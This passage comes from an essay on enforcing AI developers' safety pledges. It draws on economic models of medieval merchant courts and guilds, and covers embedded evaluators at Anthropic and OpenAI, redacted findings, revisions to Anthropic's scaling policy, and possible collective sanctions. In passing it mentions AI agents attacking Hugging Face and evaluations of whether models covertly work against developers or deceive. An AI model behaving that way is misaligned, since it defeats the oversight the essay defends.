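A record can lose its force long before it lapses if people expect it to lapse. In the most demanding example from the 1990 model, a cheat had to give up 6 to stay in good standing, and a clean record was worth 6.03. That example assumed the judge would always be there. If he has a one-in-ten chance of stopping work after each season and nobody would replace him, the effective discount factor falls from 0.9 to 0.81. The clean record is worth only 0.67 × 0.81/0.19, or about 2.86, and the cheat would rather lose it than give up 6. An AI developer deciding whether to delay a launch might likewise care little about a score on a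 website that one volunteer could close next year.

### Letting evaluators inside

Outside testers used to receive a finished model shortly before its public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is often too late, because some of the worst dangers could arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release. These dangers also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, cites an attack by OpenAI's AI agents on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. It argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development.

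In *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels for inspections inside AI companies. The levels range from time-limited audits of particular systems to continuous checks meant to withstand deliberate deception by the company. Higher levels justify more confidence in the auditor's findings. The paper recommended the first level as a baseline for all frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones.

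Evaluators have had some access to unreleased models. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models and read the models' raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

In the autumn Anthropic went further and began hosting embedded evaluators, who work inside its offices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets out the terms for six METR staff. They have company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly like those of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. The company encourages its employees to talk to the evaluators as they would to colleagues, and compares the evaluators to the examiners regulators place inside large banks. The comparison is generous because Anthropic, unlike a bank, can choose who examines it.

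METR publishes its own findings. Anthropic can't veto them, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was redacted.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR spent eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power and staff numbers. It took no payment beyond free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis.

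Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They said a multiple closer to 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them.

In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, where the central estimate was just below 2 and Anthropic added that exceeding 2 overall seemed plausible. METR, which could read both versions, calculated from figures in the private one that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

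Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for AI-driven research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

A tracker would have seen only the public version, but METR could compare the claim with internal figures. It had something definite to check because Anthropic had committed to a number. Even an evaluator with full internal access can do little to check a promise to take risks seriously. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that AI companies rarely make structured, standardised claims about risk that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute.

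METR had also criticised a report whose conclusion it accepted. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and agreed that the models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. But it judged the evidence inadequate, partly because Anthropic's summary of a staff survey had counted a missing answer as a "no".

Outsiders can't check much of the autumn assessment. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from this work, not only the categories in its October terms. METR could say where a redaction affected its conclusions, and it listed the kinds of evidence it could and could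 not discuss. As Brinsa notes, readers still had to trust METR's judgment more than METR thought ideal.

Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, and publishing methods for speeding up AI research might be dangerous. But a developer could also use the same right to redact to hide something embarrassing. Like the engineers who repeated readings in Gujarat, a second evaluator with access to the same files could check METR's work without publishing the redacted material.

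### OpenAI's four assessors

On 12 September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. Ten days later OpenAI published principles for outside assessors. They included time to fix problems before publication, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. On 16 November it named the first four organisations in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

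- Apollo Research is to find out whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside the company for four months.
- METR is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It can set its own priorities within that run.
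- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks from early December to examine how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation.
- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers and publish some of what it learns.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes OpenAI's programme overall, since nobody forced the company to start it, but says it doesn't meet Altman's pledge. He thinks Goodfire's role in it looks a lot like contract work.

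Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the terms. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused. It accepts no payment, although OpenAI covers computing costs and supplies equipment and workspace. Transluce controls what its report says, but OpenAI reads the report first and can ask for redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information.

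Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though it will have access to at least one. The unredacted report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If Transluce found a serious problem in a model that OpenAI never released, the committee would learn of it without the public finding out. Yet Apollo Research expects some of the most serious dangers to arise from internal use.

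Under its terms with OpenAI, Apollo Research can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. OpenAI can't demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo's team must also involve OpenAI before having any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts the team but whom the company hasn't approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation, that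 assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access. It hopes for a broader assessment in early 2027, but the details are not final. An evaluator in this position has a reason to be tactful, because the company it is judging can decide not to invite it back. Publishing the terms before the work starts is a sensible precaution, since readers can then see the limits even if the evaluator is polite about them in the final report.

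### Compared with the law merchant

The table compares the 1990 model with the AI Safety Index (middle column) and the METR and OpenAI assessments (last column).

| | Law merchant | Tracker | Embedded evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may complain? | A cheated trader who paid to check his partner first | Nobody has a formal right; the institute gathers its own evidence | Nobody has a formal right; some staff can talk to evaluators |
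| Who judges? | One judge whom traders accept | Seven volunteer experts | The evaluators, within a scope agreed with the developer |
| What goes on record? | Unpaid judgments | Grades for safety practices in general | Findings about models, tests and company claims, with redactions |
| Who checks before dealing? | Both traders, every time | Anyone who chooses to | Anyone who chooses to read the published report |
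| Who pays? | Traders, through fees | The institute, with unpaid reviewers | Often the evaluator; the developer provides computing or models |
| What follows a bad verdict? | The cheat pays damages or loses honest trade | A lower grade | A critical report |

The AI bodies have some advantages over the merchants' judge. The judge waited for somebody to complain, whereas METR searched files that no customer would ever see. The record is also free to read. But the developer knows that a hospital gives up nothing by buying an AI model without reading the Index, unlike a trader who skipped the judge's check.

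Complaints are a harder problem because a broken AI safety pledge often has no victim with a clear reason to complain. When Carlo sends Adela bad cloth, she knows that he cheated her and roughly what she lost, so she has a reason to go to the judge. A developer that skips a promised test might raise the chance of a $10 billion disaster by one in ten thousand. If the damage would fall evenly on 100 million people, that is an expected loss of one cent each. Nobody would pay to bring a complaint over a cent, and most of those people would never hear about the skipped test. If the disaster doesn't happen, they have no actual loss to point to.

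If a developer skips a test it pledged to run and harm follows, the victims may be unable to prove that the test would have prevented it. They also had no contract with the developer, and a pledge made to a government or to the public doesn't by itself entitle them to damages.

The 1990 model suggests a partial solution. The awards in its examples only covered the cost of complaining, so a complainant doesn't need to have suffered the whole loss. A developer could agree in advance to pay a fixed sum to whoever first proves a breach, perhaps an employee or a rival that delayed its own launch to finish the same tests. The payment would also tempt people to make false accusations, as compensation did among the Maghribi traders, so the judge would need good evidence. Employees would have to be able to give the judge that evidence without going through the company first.

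Some broken pledges have clear victims. A business whose files leak because a developer neglected its security knows it was harmed and may have a contract under which it can sue. In the case of Altman's pledge, the evaluators come closest to being victims, since they received less access than he had promised. Transluce could say so publicly and take disputes about its terms to OpenAI's executives and then to the Foundation's committee, but it could not appeal to an independent judge or claim damages.

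## Whether there is a shared standard for judging a broken AI pledge

Even an independent judge would have had trouble deciding whether Altman broke his pledge, because Altman promised "employee-like access" without saying what that included. A customer who wanted to punish a broken pledge would face the same problem. The customer would then have to guess what other customers had decided, because one customer leaving would achieve very little.

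### Two buyers and a seller

In *What is Law?* (2012), Hadfield and Weingast model this problem. They criticise models like the one in the 1990 law merchant paper, which Weingast co-wrote, for assuming that all traders agree on what counts as cheating. In their own model, buyers often disagree about that, and no court can make the seller pay.

Suppose Carlo sells cloth to Adela and Bruno every season. Each pays him 10 in advance, and filling an order properly costs him 6, so he makes 4 on it. Occasionally he can save the 6 on one order by sending cloth the buyer can't use. His discount factor is 0.9. If only the victim refuses to buy the next season, Carlo loses 4, which is worth 3.6 today. That is less than the 6 he saves, so he gains by cheating. If both buyers refuse for that one season, he loses 8, which is worth 7.2 today, and he is better off being honest.

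Bruno has a selfish reason to help punish Carlo for cheating Adela, even though he has to give up a season's trade to do it. Suppose good cloth is worth 16 to Bruno, and Carlo would cheat him one season in four if nobody ever punished cheating. Bruno would still make an average of 2 a season, so a season's boycott costs him 2. If Carlo were honest, Bruno would make an average of 4 more every season from the next one on, which is worth 36 today. But if Bruno keeps buying during a boycott, Adela and Carlo conclude that he has given up on the arrangement. Adela then stops boycotting too, and Carlo cheats them both whenever he can.

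A third party decides what counts as cheating, and its rules won't match Bruno's opinions exactly. If the rules cover a share *r* of what he considers cheating, they are worth 36*r* to him. With these numbers, he will join the boycott if *r* is above about 6%. Buyers can therefore enforce rules they think are mediocre, provided they agree on what the rules say.

Now suppose Carlo could save the 6 by sending cloth of a doubtful shade. He thinks there is an 80% chance that each buyer will call it a breach and stay away. His expected loss falls from 7.2 to 5.76, which is less than the 6 he saves, so he sends the doubtful cloth. If Bruno then keeps buying, Adela can't tell whether Bruno has abandoned the rules or only read them differently. Hadfield and Weingast prove their result for rules that everyone reads the same way. They expect a boycott to survive some ambiguity, but suspect there may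 be a sharp limit to how much.

### What the rules must be like

The third party could be a court, a guild or the elders of a village, and it doesn't need the power to punish. Its rules must be general enough for people to predict the verdict in a case that nobody foresaw. They must also be fairly stable, apply to future conduct and be applied as stated, because otherwise Bruno can't tell whether the rules will still protect him next year, and Carlo can't tell what to avoid.

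One body must make the final decision when the rules are unclear, as a supreme court does. Hadfield and Weingast also argue, more tentatively, that this body should be neutral and should explain its reasoning in public, so that people can predict its decisions. It should also listen to the parties, since they know things about their own deals that nobody else does.

The rules must protect everyone whose boycott is needed to deter the seller, but they can ignore everyone else. If two elite buyers can deter him on their own, the rules need not protect a peasant who also buys from him. This is troubling for AI safety because the people who might die in an epidemic that a model helped start have no large purchases to withhold.

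Neither the White House commitments nor the Seoul text names a final authority to decide whether a company has broken its pledge, so each tracker applies its own definitions.

### How far raters disagree

Investors have the same difficulty with environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings, which score companies on matters such as pollution, labour practices and board independence. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared the scores that six leading raters gave the same 924 companies in 2014. A correlation of 1 would mean that two raters' scores moved together perfectly. The correlations between pairs of raters ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, compared with 0.99 for credit ratings.

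Companies shopping for a flattering grade can't explain why ESG raters disagree more than credit raters, because issuers pay credit raters while investors pay ESG raters. Berg and colleagues think credit raters agree more because, unlike ESG raters, they have a fairly clear definition of default and can rely on financial reporting that has had a century to settle on common standards.

To find out where the disagreement came from, they sorted the raters' 709 indicators into 64 categories and divided the gap into three parts:

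- Measurement accounts for 56%. Two raters may both judge labour practices, one by staff turnover and the other by the number of lawsuits from workers.
- Scope accounts for 38%. One rater may count lobbying while another leaves it out.
- Weight, meaning how much each category counts towards the total, accounts for only 6%.

The split depends partly on how the researchers sorted the indicators, but another classification and data from 2017 gave similar results. Raters would therefore have to agree on what to look at and how to measure it, since agreeing only on weights would achieve little.

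A company that scored well with a rater in one category also tended to score well with that rater in the others, and this effect explained 15% of the variation in category scores. The AI Safety Index could have a similar problem, because each of its experts grades a company in all six domains.

Berg and colleagues warn that companies have less reason to improve when raters send them mixed signals. AI trackers already put different companies first, with Anthropic leading the Index and SaferAI's ratings and OpenAI leading the ranking of White House signatories. All three could be right, since they cover different subjects and dates, but a company can advertise whichever result it likes.

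It can be much easier to agree on whether a company broke a specific pledge than on how responsible it is overall. A pledge to "publish a framework by February 2025" can be checked against its deadline, like a loan repayment, but judging whether a company "takes safety seriously" is more like assigning an ESG score. Raters can also agree and still be wrong, as credit raters were about many of the mortgage securities that failed in 2008.

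### Thirty questions about eight commitments

Wang and colleagues had to supply the missing definitions before they could score the White House commitments. They turned phrases from the text into yes-or-no questions, two to seven for each commitment. The promise to protect model weights became three questions about whether a company has cybersecurity practices for its weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff can reach the weights. The sixteen companies averaged 17% on these three questions, compared with 53% on all 30. Eleven companies, including Meta, Nvidia and Apple, scored zero on the three.

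Yes-or-no questions prevent arguments over partial credit, but scorers still have to interpret them. One question is whether a company "empowers" its trust and safety teams. Wang and colleagues refined their criteria when scorers disagreed. They published the refined criteria two years after the first companies had signed, so no company could have consulted them when deciding what to do in 2023.

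The companies signed slightly different promises. The July 2023 text covered only models more powerful than any company had yet released, while the September text covered any model more powerful than the signatory's own best. A July signatory that stayed behind the leaders could therefore keep releasing models the pledge didn't cover, whereas a September signatory's next upgrade would be covered however far behind the company was. Some signatories also build few models of their own, which makes a score of zero for protecting model weights less damning for them. Wang and colleagues recommend writing commitments for particular kinds of company and stating in advance what evidence would show that a company had kept them.

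The researchers counted only what companies had published about themselves. A company got a "yes" for describing a practice, whether or not the practice worked or an outsider had checked it, and a "no" if it had published nothing adequate. Leaks and press reports were excluded, so a newspaper could have exposed a signatory's poor security without changing the company's score. The researchers chose this method partly out of fairness, since it lets companies control their own results.

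A company's silence proves that it broke a promise only if it had promised to publish something. Of the eight White House commitments, only the sixth, on public reporting, included such a promise. For the others, Wang and colleagues suggest that each signatory should publish an account of what it has done within six months of signing. That would at least replace some unexplained scores of zero with claims that others could check.

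### Twelve frameworks

Company safety frameworks are often more specific than joint pledges, but each company writes its own. METR compared twelve frameworks in December 2025 and found that all twelve described safeguards for released models, and eleven described security for model weights. Only nine set capability thresholds, and only seven companies said they would try to draw out a model's full abilities during tests. Six companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Emirati developer G42) had conditions for halting both development and deployment, while Cohere had no conditions for halting either.

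Even where companies cover the same danger, they measure it differently. The table shows one threshold for biological weapons from each of four frameworks.

| Developer | Whom the model helps | How much help crosses the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | People with basic technical training | Significant help in making and using a weapon |
| OpenAI | Novices with basic relevant training | Meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 |
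| Google DeepMind | People or groups with low to medium resources | Enough to add expected harm on a severe scale, compared with having no generative AI |
| Microsoft | People of medium skill, such as science graduates | Meaningful help in developing and delivering a known threat |

A model that helps a novice make a known but fairly weak chemical or biological agent might cross OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's. Berg and colleagues found this to be the largest measurement problem. The frameworks also differ in scope. OpenAI's covered AI systems that improve themselves, while Meta's covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, so Meta could not have broken its framework by automating AI research too fast.

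Regulators may bring some convergence, since signatories to the EU's Code of Practice are expected to define measurable levels of risk. But all twelve frameworks allow for revision, so even a precise promise may later change.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the framework required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind.

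The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* was more exact. If a model needed stronger protections that weren't ready, Anthropic would look for an equally safe stopgap. If it found none, it would withdraw the model from use or, where the problem was security, delete the weights. It would also pause the training of any equally capable model until the required security was in place. A footnote said Anthropic might lower its requirements if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, though it would then admit the overall risk and press the US government to act.

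Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, moved competitors from the footnote to the centre. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, about which it says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". An appendix lists what Anthropic will do in three situations:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match its highly capable model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained.
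- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.
- If one competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

These promises don't cover a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, which is when a pause would set Anthropic back most. That situation could be common. If Anthropic had four close competitors and each independently had an 80% chance of taking strong precautions, all four would do so only about 41% of the time. Anthropic would also need strong evidence about each competitor, and it admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

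In April, version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* added that the company remains free to pause in other circumstances. The current version, 3.4, says Anthropic would "strongly consider" doing so. Anthropic was always free to pause, so customers learn what it intends but get no promise they can enforce.

Other developers also set conditions for stopping. METR quotes OpenAI's policy of not releasing a model with "High" capabilities until it had sufficiently reduced the risks, and of requiring safeguards even during development at the "Critical" level. Meta said it would stop developing a model that posed a critical risk it could not reduce. The Index's reviewers have since criticised four leading companies for weakening or dropping such promises, so Anthropic's rewrite was not an isolated case.

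Anthropic gives a serious reason for the change. If a careful developer pauses while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Firstpost reports that the company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Developers therefore face a prisoner's dilemma with a large gain from going first. Promising to be careful if everyone else is careful can solve it, but only if each developer can see what the others are doing. Otherwise, they may all wait indefinitely for evidence that the others are being careful.

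### Who decides that a threshold has been crossed

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows how much depends on definitions. Version 3.0 set it at the point where a model could compress two years of AI progress into one. That could mean doubling either the pace of progress or researchers' productivity, and in April Anthropic clarified that it meant the pace. In July it also excluded cases where AI tools make progress much faster than it would otherwise be but the overall pace is steady or slowing. Anthropic said the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

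On 10 November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) notes that a document about the company's newest model, dated 9 November, says the model has not met the threshold. Both statements can be true because the policy also covers expected progress across several models.

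But the first two promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, those that Anthropic concludes have crossed the threshold. They could take effect soon if such a model is imminent and either Anthropic is clearly ahead or all its competitors are careful. The filing doesn't name the future models or give expected dates for them. Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Customers would have to ask the company whether it is now committed to a delay.

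Giving outsiders more access doesn't always settle the matter. Even with confidential data, METR called it only plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by mid-July, and most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not, according to Zinner. In Hadfield and Weingast's model, somebody would have to give a final answer, even in a close case. Under the current policy, that person is an Anthropic employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, who also helps to propose changes to the policy.

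### Whether a revision is a breach

Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe version 3.0 broke the company's commitments. A LessWrong commenter, replying to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argued that the old policy clearly read as unconditional, and that if Anthropic had meant to pause only when others did, it could have written that.

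The post, also published on the Effective Altruism Forum as *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, is a personal defence by someone who had pushed for the change. It points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might if rivals were less careful. But it concedes that people easily got the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that the company was responsible. Although they prefer honesty to promises that a company won't keep, Williams and Freund worry in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that other developers will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

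The May 2025 policy let Anthropic's board approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company. Anthropic published the new text and its reasons, whereas some companies have quietly edited their climate targets. The rewrite therefore did not breach the old policy as worded.

Adela can change her terms before Bruno ships his cloth, but not once it is at sea. Anthropic said in February that the situation it feared, with one developer pausing while others continued, had not yet arisen. That supports treating the rewrite as a change of terms rather than a breach. But two weeks earlier Anthropic had said it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed the earlier version of its AI research threshold. And anyone who had joined the company, or opposed stricter laws, because of the promise to pause had already relied on the old terms,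 much as Bruno does when he ships his cloth.

The Seoul pledge is a bigger obstacle for Anthropic, which signed it. Signatories promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks are too great, even if a competitor does, and Anthropic can't amend that text by itself. Anthropic can rewrite its own policy without breaking the pledge, but it probably would break the pledge if it went ahead with such a model because a rival had.

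A record-keeper could therefore list a weakened promise as a withdrawal, with its date, and call the change a breach only if the company was already bound to act or had promised not to change the promise. Withdrawals should still count against a company's reputation, because a company that withdraws each promise just before it becomes hard to keep will never break any. The record should also include revisions that strengthen a policy, such as Anthropic's in April 2026, which gave its trust the power to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and to approve the reviewers.

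The record-keeper would also have to judge a company by the version of its pledge in force at the time. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a set of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. It said the delay had improved the tests and posed minimal risk, and its next policy extended the interval to six months. The longer interval applied only to later evaluations, so the delay was still a breach, though a trivial one.

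## Who could punish an AI developer together, and whether the law allows it

Even a fair verdict on a broken pledge does a developer little harm if only a few customers leave. Similarly, medieval rulers who had promised to protect foreign merchants could rob a few and keep trading with the rest. Greif, Milgrom and Weingast (1994), in *Coordination, Commitment, and Enforcement*, argue that merchant guilds solved this problem. They use "guild" to mean any organisation that represented a group of merchants abroad, including a town government or a league of towns.

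### Why an embargo leaks

*Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State*, a chapter in which Greif later restated the argument, models a port that merchants visit every season. Suppose that when *x* merchants come, their trade is worth 2*x* − *x*²/100 in total. This peaks at 100 when 100 merchants come, so the hundredth adds almost nothing. The port charges a toll of 10% and spends half of it on protecting the merchants, which leaves a profit of 5 a season. If *d* is 0.8, its profits from all later seasons are worth 20 today.

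If the port stops protecting ten merchants, it saves 0.5 this season. If those ten then stay away, total trade falls only from 100 to 99, which costs the port 0.2 in today's money, so cheating them pays. Gossip among merchants helps deter cheating a little, but the port can respond by cheating fewer merchants at a time. Cheating one merchant saves it 0.05, and if he and two friends never return, it loses less than 0.02.

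An embargo by all 100 merchants would cost the port 20, when it could save only 5 by cheating every one of them. In general, if *t* is the toll and *c* is the cost of protection, both as shares of trade, a complete embargo deters cheating when

*c* ≤ (*t* − *c*) × *d*/(1 − *d*)

But each merchant has a reason to break the embargo. If only 20 merchants are trading, each one's goods bring in 1.8 on average instead of 1. The port can also cut their toll to 6.5% and still credibly promise them protection, because losing any of them would now hurt it. At the old toll of 10%, it can credibly promise safety to about 86 merchants. If that many return, the embargo costs the port only about 0.4, which is less than it saved by cheating the original ten.

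Merchants could sometimes punish a ruler together without a guild. Around 1050, the Maghribi traders sent their goods to Tunisia instead of Sicily until Sicily's ruler removed an extra tariff on them. But that tariff affected all of them. When a ruler cheated only a few merchants, the others needed a stronger incentive to join a boycott, which a guild could provide by threatening to take away valuable rights it controlled at home.

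German merchants in Bruges learned this slowly. In 1280 they and most of the other foreign traders moved their business to another town, and after two years Bruges promised to treat them properly. It kept its promise to the well-organised Italians and Spaniards but not to the Germans, whose local association had no power over merchants back in Germany. In 1284 a group of German towns embargoed Norway and posted ships in the Danish Straits to stop smugglers. When Bremen refused to join, the other towns shut its merchants out of every German trading post abroad. By 1358 the towns had organised themselves as the Hansa, and any town or merchant that broke their new embargo on Bruges faced permanent exclusion. Bruges offered Cologne special privileges to break the embargo, but Cologne refused, and Bruges agreed to a settlement in 1360.

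Von der Fehr and Harbord (2011), in *Coordination, Compensation and the Expansion of Trade*, dispute part of this explanation. In their version of the model, a guild has to restrict its membership but doesn't need to discipline its members. Bremen's expulsion shows that the German towns did use discipline, though the embargo might have worked without it.

A leading AI developer has so many customers that most of them, like the hundredth merchant, could leave without hurting it much. Customers would also have reason to break an embargo, as medieval merchants did. Computing power is scarce, so when some customers leave, the developer can offer the others faster service or a discount, and no guild can expel a bank or a hospital for accepting.

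### Who has something to withhold

The table rates six groups that might punish a developer for breaking a safety pledge. The ratings are rough judgments.

| Group | Power | Information | Temptation to defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large business customers | High together, low alone | Mostly what developers and trackers publish | High, since a competitor may keep using the better model |
| Government buyers | High in a large country | Can demand private evidence | High when officials want the model themselves |
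| Insurers | Moderate | Can ask for evidence before selling a policy | Moderate, since another insurer may ask for less |
| Cloud and chip suppliers | Very high | Good on computing use, poor on safety tests | Very high, since they lose sales |
| Researchers and other staff | High if many act together | The best of any group | High, since they give up pay and influence |
| Rival developers | Low, unless they also supply computing power | Good technical judgment, little inside access | High, since they face the same commercial pressures |

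A government can order all its departments to stop buying from a company, much as the rulers of Champagne ordered fair-bans. In 2021, Texas barred state bodies from contracting with companies that divest from fossil fuels. It accused BlackRock, the world's largest investment manager, of boycotting fossil fuels and blacklisted it (Bernd, 2026, *How BlackRock Became Texas' Comeback Kid*). BlackRock worked hard to regain the state's favour. It got off the list in 2025 and the next year announced a $30 million gift to train electricians in Texas.

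Officials can also use the government's buying power to punish a developer for keeping limits on how its models are used. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought assurances that the military would not use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. A federal appeals court upheld the designation in September 2026, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

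Like lenders, insurers have a selfish reason to care about safety, because they pay when something goes wrong, but only up to a limit. In the earlier example, skipping a test adds a one-in-ten-thousand chance of a $10 billion disaster. The expected damage is $1 million, but an insurer that covers only the first $500 million expects to pay an extra $50,000. A premium increase of that size would hardly persuade a leading developer to delay a launch. Insurers would have more influence if the law made developers carry much larger policies.

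Cloud and chip companies could do the most damage, since a developer without computing power can neither train nor sell a large model. One supplier might be enough if the developer couldn't quickly move elsewhere. But Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI, so cutting off these customers would reduce the value of their investments. They also sell competing models, which gives them a reason to invent or exaggerate a rival's breach.

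### Staff who leave

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon, who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, quit the industry and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives (BNN Bloomberg, *‘They’re playing with our lives’*, 2026). A month later Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, asked others to follow in an open letter in Transformer, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). He argues that safety work inside the companies isn't slowing a dangerous race enough. He accepts that there are real reasons to stay, mainly that employees have far more information and resources than the public.

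Bengio quotes Coxon's account of colleagues who feel resigned to the race and try to make their own work as safe as possible. Their reasoning resembles that of a merchant who sees no point in being the only one to stay away from a port. If each believes that the race will continue without them, none has much reason to give up a well-paid job. A developer that is losing researchers also has more reason to offer better terms to those who remain, just as a port that is losing merchants does.

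An exodus of safety-minded staff may also make a company less careful, whereas merchants who stay away from a port don't make it any worse governed. And outsiders would lose some of the people most likely to notice and report a broken pledge.

For these reasons, I think Bengio's call would work better for moving talent to safer projects than for enforcing pledges. It isn't tied to any particular breach, so developers can't be sure that keeping their pledges would stop people from leaving. But Bengio does make leaving easier by offering somewhere to go. He founded LawZero, a nonprofit trying to build AI that is safe by design, and says Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to its work.

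Employees have more influence when they threaten to leave together unless the company meets a specific demand. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft unless the board reinstated Sam Altman, whom it had just dismissed. Altman was back within days. The threat was credible partly because Microsoft had offered them jobs and everyone could see how many colleagues had signed. Researchers could make a similar threat to enforce a safety pledge, for instance to resign if their company releases a model without finishing its biological-weapons tests. It would be harder to get so many signatures if keeping the pledge might reduce the value of employees' shares.

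### Two industries that tried to discipline themselves

A developer's competitors might punish it if they expect its mistakes to hurt them too. For example, a gas leak in 1984 at a plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of chemical makers generally. The plant belonged to a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide. In the late 1980s the American chemical industry's trade association launched Responsible Care, a programme of safety and environmental codes that every member had to adopt.

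*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) used government records of toxic emissions to test the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. Members polluted more than comparable non-members and improved more slowly. The industry association had not expelled anyone for breaking its codes and did not at first require outside inspections. A polluting company could therefore join, benefit from the programme's good reputation and change very little.

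Later research is more mixed. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger compared plants between 1988 and 2001 and also found that Responsible Care members polluted more than similar plants outside the programme. But in a separate paper they estimated that the programme reduced industrial accidents by about 70%. One possible reason is that an explosion damages a company's own equipment and hurts its workers, whereas much of the harm from pollution falls on other people. AI developers might likewise cooperate well on protecting their model weights but badly on reducing dangers to other people.

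American nuclear operators built a much stricter system after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects each plant about every two years. Many of the inspectors come from other operators' plants. INPO doesn't publish its grades, but it shares them with the industry's chief executives, so the head of a badly run plant has to face peers who know its grade. The industry's mutual insurer also considers the grades when it sets premiums.

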